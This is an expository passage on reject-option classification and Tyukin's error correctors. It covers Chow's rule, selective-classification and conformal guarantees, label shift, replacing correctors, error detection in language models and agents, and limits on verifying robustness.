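Tyukin and colleagues propose treating a rejection as a signal to abstain and forward the case to an expert or another model. The theory of when to abstain goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the loss is C for a wrong answer, R for a rejection and zero for a right answer, the rule is to reject whenever the probability that the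 answer is wrong exceeds R/C.

With two classes and R/C = 0.2, the system should answer only if one class has a probability above 0.8. It makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A system can therefore follow the rule without precise probabilities, as long as it can tell which side of the cut-off each case falls on.

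The corrector doesn't estimate a probability for each case either, but it sorts the decisions with a given label into two groups, and an operator can apply Chow's rule to each group. The corrector in the earlier example rejects 81% of wrong "cat" labels and accepts 81% of right ones. If the classifier's "cat" labels are wrong 10% of the time, about 32% of the rejected labels are wrong, against 2.5% of the accepted ones. Referring the rejected labels to a person is worthwhile if an error is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a referral. If an error is more than about 39 times as bad, the person should check the accepted labels too, which makes the corrector unnecessary.

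If only 1% of the "cat" labels are wrong, about 96% of the rejected labels are right, and referral is worthwhile only if an error costs at least 24 times as much as a referral. An operator can safely use the guaranteed rates in these calculations instead of the true ones, because higher true rates would only mean that more of the rejected labels, and fewer of the accepted ones, are wrong. But the guarantees don't supply the costs or the classifier's own error rate.

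The operator can also choose Δ by cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a rule that is equivalent in theory to Chow's and uses a curve showing the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. Each value of Δ gives the corrector one point on such a curve, so the operator can choose the Δ with the lowest total cost. Comparing thresholds this way requires the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound rather than the ranking argument.

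Often nobody can put a number on the harm an error does. Franc and colleagues consider two aims that don't require one. An operator can set a target for the error rate among accepted answers and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. A museum whose specialist has time for 200 sherds a week would want the second. Franc and colleagues prove that all of these aims lead to the same strategy, which is to answer the cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off. A score should therefore be judged by how well it ranks cases by risk, which a rejection guarantee alone does not show.

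### Guarantees on the accepted answers

As in the "cat" example, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones depends on more than the rejection rate. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove a formula for this share when a language model repeats a fixed task and a judge, usually another language model, accepts or rejects each answer. In their experiments, the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, 3.6% of the answers accepted by one such judge are wrong. If the judge still accepted 25% of wrong answers but only 25% of right ones, that share would rise to 10%.

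*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that bounds this share directly. Like the corrector, the method starts from a trained classifier, any confidence score and a fresh labelled sample. The user sets a target error rate and a confidence level, and the algorithm uses binary search to find a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the error rate. Because it tests several thresholds, it divides the permitted probability of failure among the steps.

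On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target of 1% error with 99.9% confidence and used about 5,000 labelled images. The resulting system answered 79% of the fresh test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those answers. Its score was the network's largest output, the obvious baseline, which the pottery test did not include.

This method does not require the operator to find any errors. If the threshold is fixed in advance and 299 randomly chosen accepted answers are all right, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. The same binomial bound works for the corrector. In the pottery test, 49 of 157 accepted answers were wrong. If the photographs were independent, the true share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most about 38%, with 95% confidence.

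Conformal prediction instead gives a set of labels for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An operator could accept only the sets with a single label and refer the rest, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to the single-label sets alone. If 1,000 inputs produce 500 such sets, all 100 of the expected misses could be among them, and 20% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

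In the journal version, Tyukin and colleagues write that "in contrast to existing works" their bounds are distribution-free, valid for finite samples and computable from the corrector's training data alone. Their bounds do differ in this way from Chow's rule, which requires known probabilities, and from the earlier correctors. But conformal prediction and the work of Geifman and El-Yaniv, neither of which the conference paper cites, provide guarantees with all three properties.

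The corrector does add a pair of rates for each label that do not depend on how often the classifier errs. If the classifier is given harder inputs and makes twice as many errors, but of the same kinds, the bound of Geifman and El-Yaniv no longer holds. The corrector's two rates remain valid, and an operator who knows the new error rate can use them to recalculate the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

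### When class frequencies change

Deployment often changes how common each class is without changing the inputs within each class. This is called label shift, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) gives medical diagnosis and object recognition as examples. The journal version's claim that the corrector's bounds can be used under label shift is only partly true for the two guarantees of Theorem 1.

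The acceptance guarantee still holds when class frequencies change. For the label "cat", it covers cats that the classifier labels correctly, and these look the same however common cats become. The rejection guarantee covers everything else that the classifier labels "cat". With two classes, these errors all come from the other class, so this guarantee holds too. With three or more, they come from several classes, and their mix changes with the class frequencies, so the guarantee may no longer hold.

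Suppose the classifier mistakes 10% of dogs and 10% of foxes for cats. The corrector rejects 95% of the mislabelled dogs but only 50% of the mislabelled foxes, which look more like cats. In a town where dogs are nine times as common as foxes, it rejects 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 91%, of wrong "cat" labels. In a forest where foxes are nine times as common as dogs, it rejects about 55%. A guarantee, based on data from the town, that the corrector rejects at least 90% of wrong "cat" labels would be false in the forest, even though each species looks the same in both places.

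Any bound built from these rejection guarantees has the same weakness. A bound for the whole system has a second weakness, because it should weight each predicted label by its share of all errors, and those shares also change with the class frequencies.

An operator can restore the guarantee by grouping the known errors for each label by their true class. Each group gets its own threshold, and the corrector uses the highest one for that label. It then rejects errors from every class at the guaranteed rate or better, whatever the mix of true classes among the errors. But q classes make q(q − 1) groups, which is 20 for the five pottery forms. The 45 known errors for Dr38 would be split among four groups, an average of about 11 each, and the higher threshold would reject more correct answers.

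Conformal prediction already has a version of this repair, which calibrates each true class separately. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains that the resulting prediction sets stay valid when class proportions change. However, the sets are larger, especially when the classes are hard to tell apart.

In an experiment in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024), the calibration sample held 2,000 CIFAR images, of which 10% were birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs. Each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the methods that pooled the classes could fall far short of the guaranteed rate, while the methods that calibrated each class separately met it.

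A less demanding approach is to estimate the new class frequencies and reweight the old examples to match, but the estimates introduce error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, tested such methods on predicting molecular properties. When the class frequencies shifted strongly, all of the methods lost some of their intended reliability because they estimated the shift from the model's predictions of the missing labels.

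### Replacing the corrector

Sometimes the inputs within a class also change, for instance when a museum buys a new camera. Tyukin and colleagues propose updating or replacing the corrector while leaving the classifier unchanged. This is easy to engineer, but a new corrector needs new labelled errors from the changed setting. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, with no restriction on how the data may change, no rule can recover the right threshold for every class without new labels.

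Collecting those labels takes time. If a classifier gives 100 "cat" labels a day and 2% are wrong, a person who checks all of them needs more than three weeks to find 45 errors. Until then the operator has no valid guarantee. The cases that the old corrector refers to people aren't enough, since they include only errors that the corrector caught. Someone also has to check a random sample of accepted decisions to learn about the errors it missed.

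The operator also has to notice the change, and the rejection rate is an easy sign to monitor. In the "cat" example, the corrector rejects about 25% of labels when 10% are wrong and about 38% when 30% are wrong. A jump of that size suggests a change, though a steady rate does not rule one out.

Entirely new kinds of input are harder to handle. The pottery classifier has to give every sherd one of its five labels, so it will mislabel every sherd of a sixth form. If the corrector's examples contained no sherds of that form, the theorem gives no bound on how many of them the corrector will accept.

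### Language models and agents

Recent work on language models supports the basic idea that a small device can detect a model's errors from its activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes detectors trained on plain arithmetic and then applied to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One detector flagged 178 wrong results and 22 right ones, so 89% of its flags were justified. These counts do not give the share of all errors that it caught, which is what a rejection guarantee bounds. Theorem 1 also would not apply, because the word problems came from a different distribution than the training examples.

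Repair was much less successful than detection. When the researchers asked the model to revise the flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, although the best prompts left all the right ones intact. For a system like this, referring flagged steps to a person or a stronger model looks better than asking the same model again.

It seems hard to detect errors without labelled examples of them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that sees a growing list of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. The detector must eventually decide whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is exactly as hard as working out which of many possible sets of truths the examples come from, a classical problem that has no solution for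 most collections of sets. A detector that has seen only truths may be unable to tell a falsehood from a truth it has not yet seen. If the list also contains false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of sets.

This fits the corrector's need for known errors, but it is little help in predicting how well a corrector will work. The result guarantees only that the detector will eventually be right, not that it will be right after a given number of examples. It also concerns whether a model makes any false statements, while a corrector has to judge each answer.

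Rautenberg and Schippkus reduce errors by asking the judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote. In 10,000 simulated runs, the share of wrong answers selected fell as the number of votes increased, in line with their theorem. But their judge was synthetic and designed to make independent mistakes. A corrector always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so repeating the question would not reduce its errors.

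The guarantee is even harder to rely on for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a corrector rejects 90% of wrong steps and accepts 95% of right ones. If the errors are independent, the corrector accepts at least one wrong step in about 10% of tasks. It also rejects about five right steps per task. In practice the errors will not be independent, because each step depends on earlier ones. A rejection can also change what the agent does next, leading it into situations unlike those that supplied the labelled examples.

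### Why accuracy and robustness are hard to verify

Tyukin has since argued that the difficulty is more general than any one method. His May 2025 slides in Russian, *О границах верифицируемой устойчивости и надежности Искусственного Интеллекта, построенного на эмпирических данных* ("On the limits of verifiable robustness and reliability of artificial intelligence built on empirical data"; Tyukin, 2025), present a theorem about networks that classify every training and test example correctly. For a very large family of data distributions, such a network can still be unstable on nearly half of those examples, meaning that a tiny change to the input flips the answer. In high dimensions, almost any small random change is enough to flip it.

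For the same data, there is also a network of the same design that is both accurate and stable. Its weights may be almost identical to those of the unstable network or very different, so an engineer can't tell from the weights or the test score which one training has produced. The theorem establishes that such data distributions exist, but it does not establish how often real data resemble them.

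Tyukin attributes the problem to a mismatch in growth rates. For many kinds of model, the number of ways to divide a sample into classes grows only polynomially with the size of the sample. But infinitely many models can produce each division, and the number of conditions under which a model would need checking grows exponentially with the dimension. Tyukin says one reason verification matters is that easily corrected systems are open to hidden tampering.

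The corrector avoids this explosion by reducing each decision to one number, but its guarantee covers only average performance over cases like those in the sample. A corrector can reject 90% of errors on such cases and still change its decision when someone slightly alters a photograph.

The slides are in some tension with the 2024 work. Tyukin now counts learning without assumptions about the data among the main sources of vulnerability, whereas the corrector's main attraction was that it needed no assumptions about the data's distribution. He suggests new ways of training, or systems that change over time, because the theorem applies to models with a fixed architecture in static conditions. Regularly replacing a corrector would be a small step in that direction, but each replacement would need its own labelled errors.
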